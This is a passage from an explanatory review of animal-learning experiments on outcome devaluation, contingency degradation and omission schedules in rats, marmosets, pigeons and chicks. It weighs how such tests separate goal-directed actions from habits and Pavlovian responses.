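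In extinction after lithium chloride, these rats' opening action did not change, but the eight rats with an aversion performed the final action much less often than the eight injected six hours later (F = 11.9, where about 4.6 would have been significant). The illness also affected the two actions to significantly different degrees (F = 5.5). Before the illness, both groups had performed both actions at similar rates, between 5.5 and 6.9 times a minute.

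The opening action may have become a routine with no connection to the sucrose. A second experiment tested this with 16 new rats, all given lithium chloride immediately after their sucrose session. The next day, with the lever and chain removed, eight rats received 30 small portions of sucrose in the chamber and the other eight received water. The extinction test followed a day later.

Like the sick rats in the first experiment, the rats that had tasted only water performed the opening action much more than the final one (F = 32.5). The rats that had tasted sucrose again performed the opening action less than the water group did (F = 7.0), and not reliably more than the final action. Both groups performed the final action equally rarely. When the sequence later earned sucrose, both groups reduced their responding to a similar degree, so the second taste had not worked by strengthening the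 aversion.

Both experiments were small, with eight rats in each group, but their results agree with each other and with the earlier work on the panel. In the second experiment, the rats tasted the disgusting sucrose in the training chamber, so they may have come to dislike the chamber as well as the sucrose. Disliking the chamber should have reduced the final action too, but that action was already rare and could not fall much further. A choice between two actions for two foods, such as Lopez and colleagues used with thirst, would have settled the question.

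### Why the distance from the food might matter

Balleine and colleagues consider several explanations, one of which is that a rat's idea of the outcome may become more precise as the rat gets closer to it. An early action would then go with a vague idea of something good to drink, and a late one with the specific taste of sucrose, which is what the illness spoils. This fits the first experiment, but it does not explain why tasting sucrose again should make the vague idea more precise.

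A different version of this account explains the results better. The final action may be associated with the most noticeable features of the sucrose, such as its sweetness, and the opening action with less noticeable ones. If illness first makes the noticeable features unpleasant, only the final action will change at once. When the rat tastes the sucrose again, it experiences the less noticeable features together with a taste that is now disgusting, so they become unpleasant too and the opening action also declines.

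The remaining and best-supported explanation, which Dickinson and Balleine had set out in 1994 in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, involves two processes. In the first, things near the food become Pavlovian signals for it and motivate the animal to act. This effect changes as soon as the animal's needs or aversions change, even if it hasn't tasted the food again. In the second, the animal uses its knowledge of what its action produces and the value it has learned for that outcome. Actions close to the food depend heavily on the signals, while earlier ones depend on the learned value. Dickinson's trip to the melon stall fits this explanation. He walked there because of the old value of melon, but lost his appetite as soon as he saw the slices.

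Balleine and colleagues cite two further findings that they think support this explanation. In a 2003 experiment by Corbit and Balleine, a separate signal for food increased the last action of a sequence but not the first, while tasting the food again changed only the first. In rats with damage to one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, signals for food no longer increased pressing, but devaluation still reduced it. Damage to the neighbouring part had the opposite effects.

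If this explanation is right, Rescorla's result and the Cambridge results are both sound, but the experiments measured different things. Rescorla's rats may have avoided the lever because seeing it reminded them of a food that had made them ill. A choice between two different objects cannot rule out this Pavlovian effect.

### Wrong answers in both directions

An experimenter may wrongly call an action a habit when the animal does not yet know that the food has changed in value. Heyes and Dickinson illustrate this with the thirst experiments. A researcher makes hungry rats thirsty, sees no change in what they do for sucrose, and concludes that no desire for sucrose lies behind their behaviour. This is wrong, because rats that had drunk sucrose while thirsty would have changed their behaviour.

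A reacquisition test does not remove this danger. It shows that the food has lost its value for a rat that tastes it, but the rat may not have known that during the extinction test. The second sequence experiment showed that the opening action depended on the value of the sucrose once the rats had learned that value. Many experimenters would have taken the same action for a habit in the first experiment, because the rats gave it up only when it brought them real sucrose. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by letting the animal taste the food again in its new state, away from the lever, before the test. Devaluation by satiety includes this step automatically, and so do several rounds of illness.

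An experimenter who measures only a response made right next to the food may make the opposite mistake and count it as goal-directed. Such a response may fall immediately after devaluation because of a Pavlovian signal. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, one of the most striking differences between instrumental actions and Pavlovian responses is that instrumental actions react slowly to changes in hunger and thirst.

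Heyes and Dickinson recognise that there must be a limit to explaining away failed tests. If a researcher can always say that the wrong thing was changed, no result can count against the claim that an animal acts on its beliefs and desires. Explaining a failure by incentive learning avoids this problem because it makes a testable prediction. An animal that failed for lack of experience should pass after tasting the food in its new state. If it still fails, the case for a habit is stronger.

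The experiments also bear on what "current value" means in the desire criterion. The rats' early actions followed the value they had learned from past tastes, not the value the outcome would have had if they had consumed it then. Thirst alone did not give a rat a desire for sucrose, and illness alone did not remove one. A rat that keeps working for a drink it would now spit out may therefore be acting on an outdated desire.

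## Rats given food whether or not they press

The experiments with thirst and illness changed how much a rat wanted a food but did not change the relation between pressing and food. They therefore test the desire criterion for goal-directed action more than the belief criterion. A rat that had learned only that pressing and pellets go together could still pass a devaluation test. It would press less once it no longer wanted the pellets, even if they would have arrived without pressing.

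To test whether a rat knows that pressing causes food to arrive, an experimenter has to change how much pressing affects the chance of getting food, while still pairing presses with food as before. The usual method is contingency degradation, in which the rat can still earn pellets by pressing but also gets them without pressing.

### How free food removes the contingency

Psychologists write the contingency between an action and an outcome as ΔP, where P(O|A) is the probability of the outcome when the animal acts and P(O|no A) is its probability when the animal does not:

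ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|no A)

In an invented example, a rat presses a lever in 400 of the 1,200 seconds of a 20-minute session. Each second with a press has a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet, so the rat earns about 20 pellets. It gets nothing in the other 800 seconds, so ΔP is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. The experimenter then adds free food, giving every second without a press the same 1-in-20 chance of a pellet.

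| | Seconds | Pellets before free food | Pellets with free food |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a press | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Without a press | 800 | 0 | 40 |
| ΔP | | 0.05 | 0 |

The top row does not change, because pellets follow presses as often and as quickly as before. Thorndike's law of effect therefore does not obviously predict that the rat will press less. But pressing no longer affects how much the rat eats. It would get about 60 pellets whether it pressed in every second of the session or never touched the lever. Before the free food was added, a rat that never pressed would have got none. A rat that presses to get food should therefore stop.

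ΔP is negative in an omission schedule, in which a response cancels food that would otherwise have come.

### From one food to two

In 1980, L. J. Hammond introduced the schedule used in the example. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for water, and Hammond set the probability of water separately for seconds with a press and seconds without one. When water became as likely without a press as with one, the rats pressed less, although a press was still as likely to produce water as before.

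Some experimenters stop linking the food to the lever. In *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, mice learned to press for pellets on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds. For the next seven days, some mice continued as before, while others received pellets at random times on a similar schedule, whether or not they pressed. Like Hammond's schedule, this reduces the contingency to zero, but it also removes the pairing of press and pellet, which Hammond's schedule keeps. A mouse in the second group might therefore press less only because pellets rarely follow its presses any more, as the law of effect would predict.

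Free food or water could also reduce pressing for reasons unrelated to contingency. The rat may become full or spend more time at the tray. Food may also arrive while it is grooming or sniffing, and by the law of effect these activities should then become more frequent and leave less time for pressing.

Anthony Dickinson and Mulatero dealt with these problems in 1989 by using two foods. Hungry rats earned a different food with each of two actions, then also received one of the foods for free. The free food reduced the action that earned the same food more than it reduced the other action.

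Bernard Balleine and Dickinson published the best-known version of this experiment in 1998, and Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014) summarise it in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*. Rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain, one for sucrose and the other for pellets. The experimenters then delivered one of these foods free, with the same probability whether or not the rat performed the action that earned it. The rats performed that action less often, but not the other one.

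Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016), in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, give a full schedule for a later experiment of this kind. Their rats had learned to press one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate-flavoured pellets, on a ratio schedule that ended at 20 presses per pellet on average. The experimenters then gave each rat two 20-minute sessions a day, one with each lever. For half the rats the free food was grain, and for the other half it was chocolate. A rat that got free grain faced these probabilities in each second:

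| Lever in the chamber | Earned food, if the rat presses | Free food, if it does not press | ΔP for the earned food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain lever (degraded) | Grain, 0.05 | Grain, 0.05 | 0 |
| Chocolate lever (not degraded) | Chocolate, 0.05 | Grain, 0.05 | 0.05 |

The rat gets free grain in both sessions, so any general effect of free food should apply to both levers. If free grain strengthened grooming at the expense of pressing, for instance, the rat should press both levers less. To treat the levers differently, the rat has to register that the free food matches what one lever earns but not what the other earns.

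Pressing either lever leaves the expected amount of food unchanged. A press on the chocolate lever gives the rat a 1-in-20 chance of chocolate but removes a 1-in-20 chance of free grain in that second. A rat that cared only about the number of pellets would have no reason to press either lever.

### Full stomachs and trips to the tray

General fullness cannot explain a difference between the levers, but specific satiety might. A rat that has eaten free grain all day may want grain less and chocolate more. It would then press the chocolate lever for the same reason as a rat in a devaluation test, even if it had noticed nothing about contingency. The two-food design doesn't rule this out, because the free food is always of one kind.

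The small amounts of free food make it less likely that rats press less because they are full. In Natsheh and Shiflett's *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior* (2015), rats received free 45-milligram pellets with a probability of 0.05 in each second without a press, in 20-minute sessions. Even a rat that never pressed would have received about 60 free pellets a session, or 2.7 grams. When the same laboratory fed rats before a devaluation test, one strain ate about 9.5 grams in the first half hour. But the rats given free pellets had two degradation sessions a day, about an hour apart, so they may have lost some of their appetite by the end of the second. Testing them on another day is a better safeguard.

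Trips to the tray are easier to control for. Free grain sends the rat to the tray in both kinds of session, so these trips should interrupt pressing about equally often in each. Experimenters can also exclude eating time when they calculate response rates, as they did with marmosets.

A free pellet may happen to arrive just after a press. The rat cannot tell when the experimenter's one-second intervals begin and end, so it may treat the pellet as earned. *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* describes a precaution against this in a task where people tilted a pictured vending machine left or right to obtain snacks. A free snack could appear only after a full second without any action. In rats, accidental pairings would make the degraded lever seem more effective than it was, which might hide an effect of degradation but cannot explain why rats press less.

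### Food credited to the chamber

Another rival explanation is that rats respond to contingency without comparing what happens with and without a press. On this view, the chamber and the press compete to become the signal for food. Free pellets arrive when only the chamber is present, so the rat comes to expect pellets just from being there. A pellet that follows a press is then no surprise, and the link between press and pellet weakens.

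The theory of Pavlovian learning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 makes this precise. The animal's expectation of food is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present. Those signals gain strength when the animal gets more food than it expects and lose strength when it gets less. If the animal learns equally fast from food and from its absence, this sum settles at the probability of food. In seconds without a press, only the chamber is present, so its strength settles at P(O|no A). In seconds with a press, the chamber and the press are both present, and their combined strength settles at P(O|A). The strength of the press therefore settles at the difference, P(O|A) − P(O|no A), which is ΔP. In the invented example, the chamber starts at 0 and the press at 0.05. Once free pellets are available, the chamber rises to 0.05 and the press falls to 0.

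An animal that corrected one expectation after each second could behave as if it had calculated ΔP. The two-food design does not rule this out, because the animal would learn to expect grain but not chocolate in the chamber, and only its pressing for grain would weaken.

Separate evidence shows that the surroundings compete with an action. *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice* describes an experiment by Dickinson and colleagues in which each press produced food after a delay. As the delay grew from 0 to 32 seconds, rats learned more slowly and pressed less in the end. With a 64-second delay, they did not learn at all unless they had first spent time in the chamber with no lever and no food. The rats with this earlier exposure had probably learned that the chamber did not predict food, so it competed less with the press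 when food began to arrive.

This competition theory tries to explain how rats learn that pressing brings food, so it does not support Thorndike's account, in which they learn nothing about the food. But it weakens any claim that a rat that passes the test understands that its pressing has become pointless, because the rat may only have a weaker link between pressing and that particular food.

### A choice with no food

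Most rat experiments end with a choice test in extinction, in which both levers are available but neither produces food and no free food arrives. Halbout and colleagues gave five-minute tests after five and ten days of degradation. In *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*, Halbout, Hutson and colleagues (2023) tested rats after the sixth and tenth days. Natsheh and Shiflett gave a ten-minute test the day after the last session.

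The rats may check the tray during the test, but they find no food there, so they learn nothing new about which lever earns which food. After a night's break, they are also unlikely to be full of one food. A preference for the lever whose contingency was not degraded must then come from what they learned earlier.

An extinction test after contingency degradation is nevertheless weaker than one after devaluation. A rat in a devaluation test has never pressed the lever for food it dislikes, but after degradation the rat has pressed both levers for days under the new arrangement. So its behaviour has had time to change gradually, and the extinction test cannot show how it changed.

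A rat that presses less when food also comes free has not necessarily lost its knowledge of what the lever produces. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, take the drop in pressing as a sign that animals continuously update the association between action and outcome. But Rescorla had reported in 1992 that the association could survive free deliveries of the outcome. Transfer tests, in which a signal for a food increases an action that earned the same food, later gave similar results. Rats earned two foods with a single response, then also received one of the foods for free. Signals for the two foods still increased the response to a similar extent, so the rats had apparently kept both associations.

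Crimmins, Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Response-independent outcome presentations weaken the instrumental response-outcome association*, used devaluation to test what rats retained after contingency degradation. In two experiments with two levers and two foods, free food reduced pressing on the lever that earned the same food. The rats pressed that lever even less when the food was devalued, so they apparently still knew what that lever produced.

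This conclusion was uncertain because a rat could have linked each lever with its food, as with the lever and chain in the earlier devaluation tests. Crimmins and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment with a single upright lever that rats could push left for one food and right for the other, so the lever looked the same for both foods. Free food again reduced only the response that earned the same food, but this time devaluing the food had no further effect on that response. Devaluation still reduced the response that earned the food not given free.

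Free food had evidently weakened the rats' knowledge of what the push produced. The rats were already making the degraded response less often, which left less room for devaluation to reduce it, but the single lever is the more plausible reason the result differed from the first two experiments. Free food had reduced pressing in those experiments too, and devaluation still worked.

This result makes the earlier devaluation tests harder to interpret, because rats that operate two separate objects may pass them even after the link between action and food has weakened.

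### Marmosets touching a screen

Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling one's world*, adapted the rat procedure for common marmosets, which are small South American monkeys. They were mainly studying the brain, but they first checked that undrugged monkeys were sensitive to contingency. A marmoset touched a coloured cross on a screen to get juice from a spout. The cross appeared on the left in some sessions and on the right in others, with a different juice for each side, such as strawberry or blackcurrant.

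Each test took four days, with one 12-minute session a day. On the first two days, the marmoset worked for one juice and then the other, with no free juice. A touch had a 1-in-10 chance of producing juice. On the last two days, free juice also arrived during periods without a touch. The experimenters adjusted its probability for each monkey so that the animal would notice the free juice without filling up on it. The probability was typically 0.067 per second, or about one delivery for every 15 seconds without a touch. The free juice was the one the marmoset was working for in one of these sessions and the alternative in the other.

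With the typical values, ΔP for the degraded juice fell from 0.1 to about 0.033, so touching the screen still made juice more likely, but by much less than before. An earlier marmoset study, *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning*, also degraded the contingency only in part, with a reward probability of 0.1 after a response and 0.05 without one.

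Marmosets differ greatly in how fast they respond, so Duan and colleagues expressed each monkey's rate as a percentage of its rate for the same juice without free deliveries. They also subtracted ten seconds from the session time for every delivery of juice, earned or free, because the monkeys could not touch the cross while drinking. A monkey that received 20 deliveries in the 720-second session, for example, would have 520 seconds to respond.

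The marmosets responded less when the free juice was the same as the earned juice than when it was different (p = 0.0009), and the effect of free juice depended on whether the two matched (F = 12.7, p = 0.02). Response rates began to fall early in the degraded session, then fell faster.

The difference between the two sessions came from the one in which the free juice matched the juice the marmosets were working for. Free juice of the other kind did not make them work reliably harder, or less hard, than no free juice at all (p = 0.68). This counts against another possible explanation, that working might have been more attractive when the juices differed because it gave the monkeys a second kind of juice to drink.

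When a marmoset slightly preferred one juice, Duan and colleagues always chose the other for free delivery, which weakens the experiment. They argue that this could not have produced the effect, because they compared how hard the monkey worked for each juice with how hard it worked for the same juice in a session without free deliveries. That comparison accounts for differences in the monkey's normal effort, but a monkey might still give up more easily on a juice it likes less once that juice starts arriving free. The statistics for the effect of whether the free juice matched the earned one also correspond to only five animals.

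The two crosses looked the same, so the marmosets were less likely to rely on a cross's appearance to predict the juice. In the earlier study, the pictures on the two sides differed, and Duan and colleagues think the monkeys may have linked each picture to a juice. Even with identical crosses, a monkey could link the left or right of the screen to a juice. Removing both clues would take something like the single lever that rats pushed in two directions.

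### Rats that pressed both levers alike

Natsheh and Shiflett compared the spontaneously hypertensive rat, often used as an animal model of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, with the Wistar–Kyoto rat, the strain it was bred from. Both strains learned to press one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate pellets. The experimenters then gave the rats one kind of pellet free for four or five days, and the rats chose between the levers in extinction.

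The 17 Wistar–Kyoto rats pressed the non-degraded lever more than the degraded one (t = 3.98, p = 0.001). The 11 hypertensive rats showed no significant preference (t = 0.98, p = 0.35). The difference between the strains was also significant (F = 5.12, p = 0.03), a necessary test because a significant effect in only one group can arise by chance.

The hypertensive rats had also failed a devaluation test after a control injection of salt water. When given methylphenidate (Ritalin), a drug for attention deficit disorder, they pressed more for the food they still wanted. So they had known which lever went with which food, even when they didn't use this knowledge. Natsheh and Shiflett conclude that habit dominates these rats' behaviour. But they gave no injections before the contingency test, so it isn't known whether the drug would have helped there too.

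The schedule may have contributed to the result, because free pellets came only in seconds without a press and the hypertensive rats had pressed faster during training. In the invented example, a rat that pressed in 400 of the 1,200 seconds got about 40 free pellets, while a rat that pressed in 1,000 would get only about 10. The faster rat has much less opportunity to learn that pellets come without pressing. If the hypertensive rats also pressed faster during degradation, they may have had weaker evidence of the change, in addition to any difficulty they had responding to it.

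Sensitivity to contingency can also increase while sensitivity to devaluation stays the same. Halbout and colleagues injected 20 rats with cocaine and 10 with salt water daily for 15 days, a month before training. All the groups shifted away from a devalued food, but the cocaine rats responded more strongly to degradation. In a later study, Halbout, Hutson and others found the same pattern in rats that had received THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, as adults, but not in rats that had received it in adolescence. Untreated rats usually pass both tests, as the control group did in *A role for medial prefrontal dopaminergic innervation*, by Naneix, Marchand and colleagues. But the cocaine and THC results are hard to explain if the two tests measure a single ability.

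An animal that fails a contingency test may still have noticed the change. Griffiths and colleagues report that healthy people respond less, and judge their action less effective, as an experimenter weakens the contingency. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* found that what patients with obsessive–compulsive disorder knew about the contingency did not match how they responded. Experimenters can ask people how much a button press matters, but when a rat presses both levers equally, they have only its pressing as evidence.

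## Pigeons and chicks that lose food by approaching it

On an omission schedule, an animal loses food by responding, whereas when food also comes free, it only wastes some effort. In the simplest omission schedule, food always comes if the animal doesn't respond and never comes if it does, so P(O|A) is 0, P(O|no A) is 1, and the contingency ΔP is −1. An animal that responds in order to get food should stop. In two well-known experiments, one on pigeons and one on chicks, most of the birds kept approaching something they associated with food and lost much of the food as a result.

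### Pigeons pecking a light

The pigeon experiments used a key, a small disc on the chamber wall that can light up and registers pecks. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit the key for a few seconds and then delivered grain from a feeder below it, whether or not the pigeon had pecked. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between the 20th and the 40th. Reward for pecking can't explain a pigeon's first peck, because no earlier peck had been followed by grain. Pigeons in control groups, for which the light did not come just before the grain, did not reliably peck. The light had apparently become a Pavlovian signal for food.

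After the first peck, however, grain did follow pecks, and by the law of effect this could have strengthened pecking. Williams and Williams removed that possibility in 1969. They lit the key for six seconds and then delivered grain if the pigeon had not pecked. A peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. Ten pigeons trained this way from the start all began to peck the key, and nine kept pecking. Other pigeons, which had previously earned grain by pecking, pecked slightly less under this schedule but continued for more than 1,000 trials.

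The method came from research on salivation in dogs. Sheffield cancelled the food whenever a dog salivated at the signal, and one dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials. Pecking a light was almost as hard to stop, although it looks much more like an attempt to get food than salivating does.

The light going off might have rewarded the pigeons for pecking. A peck turned the light off at once, and the pigeons could have come to find this rewarding because, on trials without a peck, the light went off just as the grain came. Schwartz tested this in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking* by leaving the light on after a peck. The pigeons still pecked on 50 to 66 per cent of trials, although pecking lost them the grain.

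Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, gave the same pigeons trials with a red key and trials with a white one. Pecking the red key cancelled the grain. On white-key trials, grain came about as often but did not depend on pecking. The pigeons kept pecking the red key, but a comparison of the two kinds of trial showed that the cancellation did influence them, so they had not simply missed the effect of their pecks.

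Pigeons can also redirect their pecks. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) describes a further experiment by Williams and Williams with a second key that lit up and went off with the first. Pecks on the second key had no effect on the grain. The pigeons came to peck mainly this harmless key, and they soon switched when the experimenters swapped the keys' roles without warning.

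Lesaint and colleagues explain the pigeons' shift to the harmless key without assuming that the birds knew what their pecks did. Grain always follows when a pigeon turns to the harmless key, but it follows the other key only if the pigeon doesn't peck, so the harmless key becomes the more attractive signal. An experiment with a third key supports this explanation. The third key stayed lit during and between trials, and pecks on it did nothing. Pigeons pecked it when it was the only key available, but it did not draw their pecks away from a key that lit up shortly before the grain. They pecked the light that better predicted when food was coming, even if pecking it cancelled the food.

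Some pigeons do stop pecking, and one on the original schedule collected more than 90 per cent of the available grain. In a more recent experiment, Sanabria and colleagues found that pecking dropped to about the level they would expect in extinction. Their key stayed lit for a fixed time whatever the pigeon did, but that alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Schwartz's key did the same and Schwartz's pigeons pecked on at least half of the trials.

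Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the pigeons themselves differed. In their computer model, two systems jointly choose each action. One learns what each action leads to, and the other learns only how attractive each object in the chamber is. Simulated pigeons that gave attraction a weight of 0.9 lost almost half of the 50 grain deliveries in each session, while those that gave it a weight of 0.2 soon stopped pecking. A single difference between birds could therefore produce both results, but the researchers chose the weights by hand to match the data, so the model is not evidence that the real birds differed in this way.

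Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, measured how long each peck lasted. Pigeons began with short pecks whatever the procedure. Rewarding short pecks differently did not change how often the pigeons made them, but long pecks did respond to reward. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding and that long ones depend on their consequences. If so, a simple count of pecks includes both Pavlovian and instrumental responses.

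### Chicks chasing a food cup

In Hershberger's *An approach through the looking-glass* (1986), photocells tracked each chick along a narrow alley, and a motor moved a food cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks the cup moved twice as far as the chick did, so they could reach it only by walking away from it, as Alice must to reach things in Lewis Carroll's story. For 20 control chicks the cup moved half as far as the chick did, so they could reach it by walking towards it.

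Suppose that the cup is d centimetres in front of a chick and the chick walks x centimetres towards it. If the cup moves twice as far, the gap becomes

d + 2x − x = d + x

so every step towards the cup makes it more distant. A chick that walks x centimetres the other way shortens the gap to d − x, and reaches the cup after walking d centimetres away from it. For a control chick the gap becomes d + x/2 − x = d − x/2. That chick can approach the cup normally but has to walk twice as far as usual.

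The chicks were four days old when training began. They had done little walking because they had lived in small cages that were dark for most of the day. They first learned to eat from the cup while it stood still. Each then had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. They started 7.6 centimetres from the cup and moved to more distant starting points after four successes in a row. Only the cup moved for half the chicks in each condition, while for the other half a box surrounding the chick moved with the cup, so everything the chick could see moved.

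| What moved | How far it moved | Trials on which the chick reached the cup | Average time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup only | Half as far as the chick | 99% | 4 seconds |
| All the surroundings | Half as far as the chick | 94% | 10 seconds |
| Cup only | Twice as far as the chick | 35% | 48 seconds |
| All the surroundings | Twice as far as the chick | 22% | 52 seconds |

The times include failed trials, each of which Hershberger counted as a full minute. After the last test he switched off the motor and gave every chick ten trials with a stationary cup. All four groups then succeeded on at least 96 per cent of trials, so the chicks that had failed could walk to the cup and wanted the food.

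Hershberger explained the failures without Pavlovian learning. In his view, a chick chooses what it wants to see rather than which muscles to move. Here it wants to see the cup growing larger as it gets closer, and its legs automatically move to reduce the difference between that and what it sees. This normally brings a chick to its food. When the cup moves away, each correction makes the difference larger, so the chick walks further in the wrong direction.

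Individual chicks differed widely. Of the ten whose surroundings all moved twice as far as they did, five never managed four successes in a row, even from the nearest starting point. They succeeded less than once a day on average, and the more active ones repeatedly chased the cup to the end of the alley. But another chick in the group evidently found a way to reach the food without looking at it, and succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways with its neck stretched up and sidestepped until a piece of shiny tape on the wall above the cup was directly in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup away like the others, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping.

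The chicks with only a moving cup did better at first and then worse. Another piece of tape marked the place in the alley where chick and cup would meet, and each chick learned to walk there, turn round and eat. With practice the chicks began to turn too early, and the sight of the cup then drew them into chasing it. By the ninth day they were doing worse than the chicks whose surroundings all moved.

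### Could the birds have had a false belief?

In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson used Hershberger's chicks to argue that approaching food is not always goal-directed. They reasoned that a chick that approached because it believed this brought food should have given up the belief when approaching drove the food away. One objection from the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff was that the chicks still reached the food on about 30 per cent of trials. That might be enough to sustain a false belief that approaching works, in which case the chicks would be acting rationally on that belief.

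In their 1995 reply, Heyes and Dickinson turned to the course of pecking in a pigeon on an omission schedule. They showed one pigeon's record over 40 trials, with two complete cycles:

1. Before the schedule began, the light had always come before food, so the pigeon pecked it on every trial.
2. Each peck cancelled the food, and the light therefore stopped signalling food.
3. The light lost its attraction, and the pigeon stopped pecking.
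4. Without pecks to cancel it, food followed the light again.
5. The light became attractive again, and the pigeon went back to pecking.

Food never follows a peck in this arrangement, which contradicts the false-belief account that a pigeon pecks because food has sometimes followed its pecks. Food returns only on trials when the pigeon holds back. A pigeon that learned from the effects of its own behaviour would therefore keep holding back, but the food made it peck again. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that the success of withholding pecks restores the useless response.

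A purely Pavlovian process would never end the pecking, because a pigeon that stopped altogether would make the light a perfect signal for food, and so as attractive as it could be. A rough calculation shows where the pecking would settle. If the pigeon pecks on a proportion p of trials, food follows the light on 1 − p of them. If its tendency to peck simply matches how often the light leads to food, pecking will settle where p = 1 − p, which is half of the trials. Real pigeons need not follow so simple a rule, although the 50 to 66 per cent that Schwartz found is not far from it.

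The reply is strong against the idea that occasional success keeps the pigeons pecking, but it is weaker for the chicks. Hershberger reports that chicks chasing the cup in the cup-only condition sometimes snatched a beakful as it moved away, which is the kind of partial reward that Allen and Bekoff's account requires. But most of the chicks' successes came from moving away from the cup, and this did not teach them to keep moving away.

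The reply also relies on one pigeon's record, which Heyes and Dickinson offer as an illustration. That record doesn't show how many pigeons go through such cycles, and the birds that Sanabria and colleagues tested mostly stopped pecking.

A pigeon that cycles indefinitely may still know that pecking loses food, just as a person may scratch a rash while knowing that scratching makes it worse. In the model by Lesaint and colleagues, one of two systems learns that pecking leads to no food, but the attraction of the light outweighs that learning. Persistent pecking on an omission schedule is therefore good evidence that the peck is not goal-directed, but much weaker evidence that the pigeon does not know what pecking does.

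### Pavlovian responses that change with the value of food

Rats behave similarly. Blaisdell describes a 1979 experiment by Holland in which a tone signalled food, but the food did not come if the rat approached the food tray during the tone. The rats learned to approach the tray anyway. Their approach was a Pavlovian response, although going to the place where food arrives looks like a sensible way to get it. Experimenters have since used omission schedules like this one to test whether mice press a lever out of habit after long training.

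An experimenter who used only outcome devaluation might have classified the response to the tray differently. Much of the evidence comes from rats that see a lever slide into the chamber for several seconds before food arrives, though they don't have to touch it. Some rats still approach the lever and lick or gnaw it. Psychologists call this sign-tracking, and the pigeons that pecked the light were doing the same thing. Other rats go to the tray and wait, which is called goal-tracking.

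Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained rats with a lever that signalled sucrose, then paired the sucrose with illness while the lever was absent. When the lever appeared again, the rats approached the tray less than before but approached the lever more. *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* similarly reports that devaluing sugar pellets reduced adult rats' visits to the tray but not their contact with the lever.

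Approaching the tray can therefore pass a devaluation test, but passing does not show that a response is instrumental. Holland's rats kept making the same kind of response even when it lost them their food.

Sign-tracking can also depend on the value of the food, at least after a thorough devaluation. In *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects* (2023), the experimenters paired the food with illness from lithium chloride four or five times in the chamber where they later tested the rats. Sign-tracking and goal-tracking both fell sharply. An earlier study that they cite found that illness reduced sign-tracking only if the devaluation took place in the test chamber. Goal-tracking also falls after weaker treatments, such as devaluation in another place or letting the rat eat its fill. Whether an experiment finds an effect on the lever response may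 therefore depend on how and where the food was devalued.

Rats also differ in how much the value of food affects their behaviour. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, rats learned that a light signalled food and then that the food made them ill. The rats that later proved to be sign-trackers in tests with a lever had kept visiting the tray when the light came on, while the others had cut their visits. Both groups had learned equally well that the light meant food and that the food meant illness, but the sign-trackers had not combined what they had learned. The tendency to sign-track is not fixed, however. Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) note in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* that goal-trackers direct more of their behaviour at the lever as training continues.

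### One pole pushed in two directions

When a lever and a chain signal different foods, devaluing one food may also make its signal less attractive to a rat. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using a single object for both actions. Lewon and Domjan describe experiments in which Colwill and Rescorla had rats push an upright rod left or right. Dickinson and colleagues used the same kind of arrangement in 1996, with a pole and a different food for each direction. The pole is paired equally with both foods, so devaluing one food may make the pole less attractive but should not make the rat favour one direction. If the rat pushes less often in the direction that earned the devalued food, it must have learned something that distinguishes the two pushes. The rats that Crimmins and colleagues trained on a single lever did this, unless the experimenters had also been giving them the food free.

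A single object can still carry different cues on its two sides. Heyes and Dawson (1990) let rats watch another rat push a joystick left or right for food. The watchers then took its place and earned food for pushing either way, but they pushed more often in the direction they had seen. Mitchell, Heyes and colleagues later repeated the test, turning the joystick through 180 degrees for half of the watchers. They concluded in *Limitations of a Bidirectional Control Procedure for the Investigation of Imitation* that scent left on the joystick by the first rat could explain this apparent imitation. Scent could also cause trouble in a devaluation test if a rat that has been eating one food leaves traces of it on the side it then pushes. An experimenter can deal with this by cleaning or turning the pole.

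Lewon and Domjan raise a further objection, which cleaning does not answer. A rat that pushes the rod left sees different surroundings, and has different sensations of position, from one that pushes it right, and these cues could become signals for the two foods. The objection is weaker if the cues arise only once the push has begun. To choose a direction by them, the rat would have to anticipate what its own movement will bring, which is close to the knowledge the experiment is meant to detect. The objection is stronger if the rat usually stands on one side of the rod to push left and on the other to push right. It might then avoid a place it associates with the devalued food, and push in the other direction only because of where it ends up standing.

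## Rats and mice trained for longer

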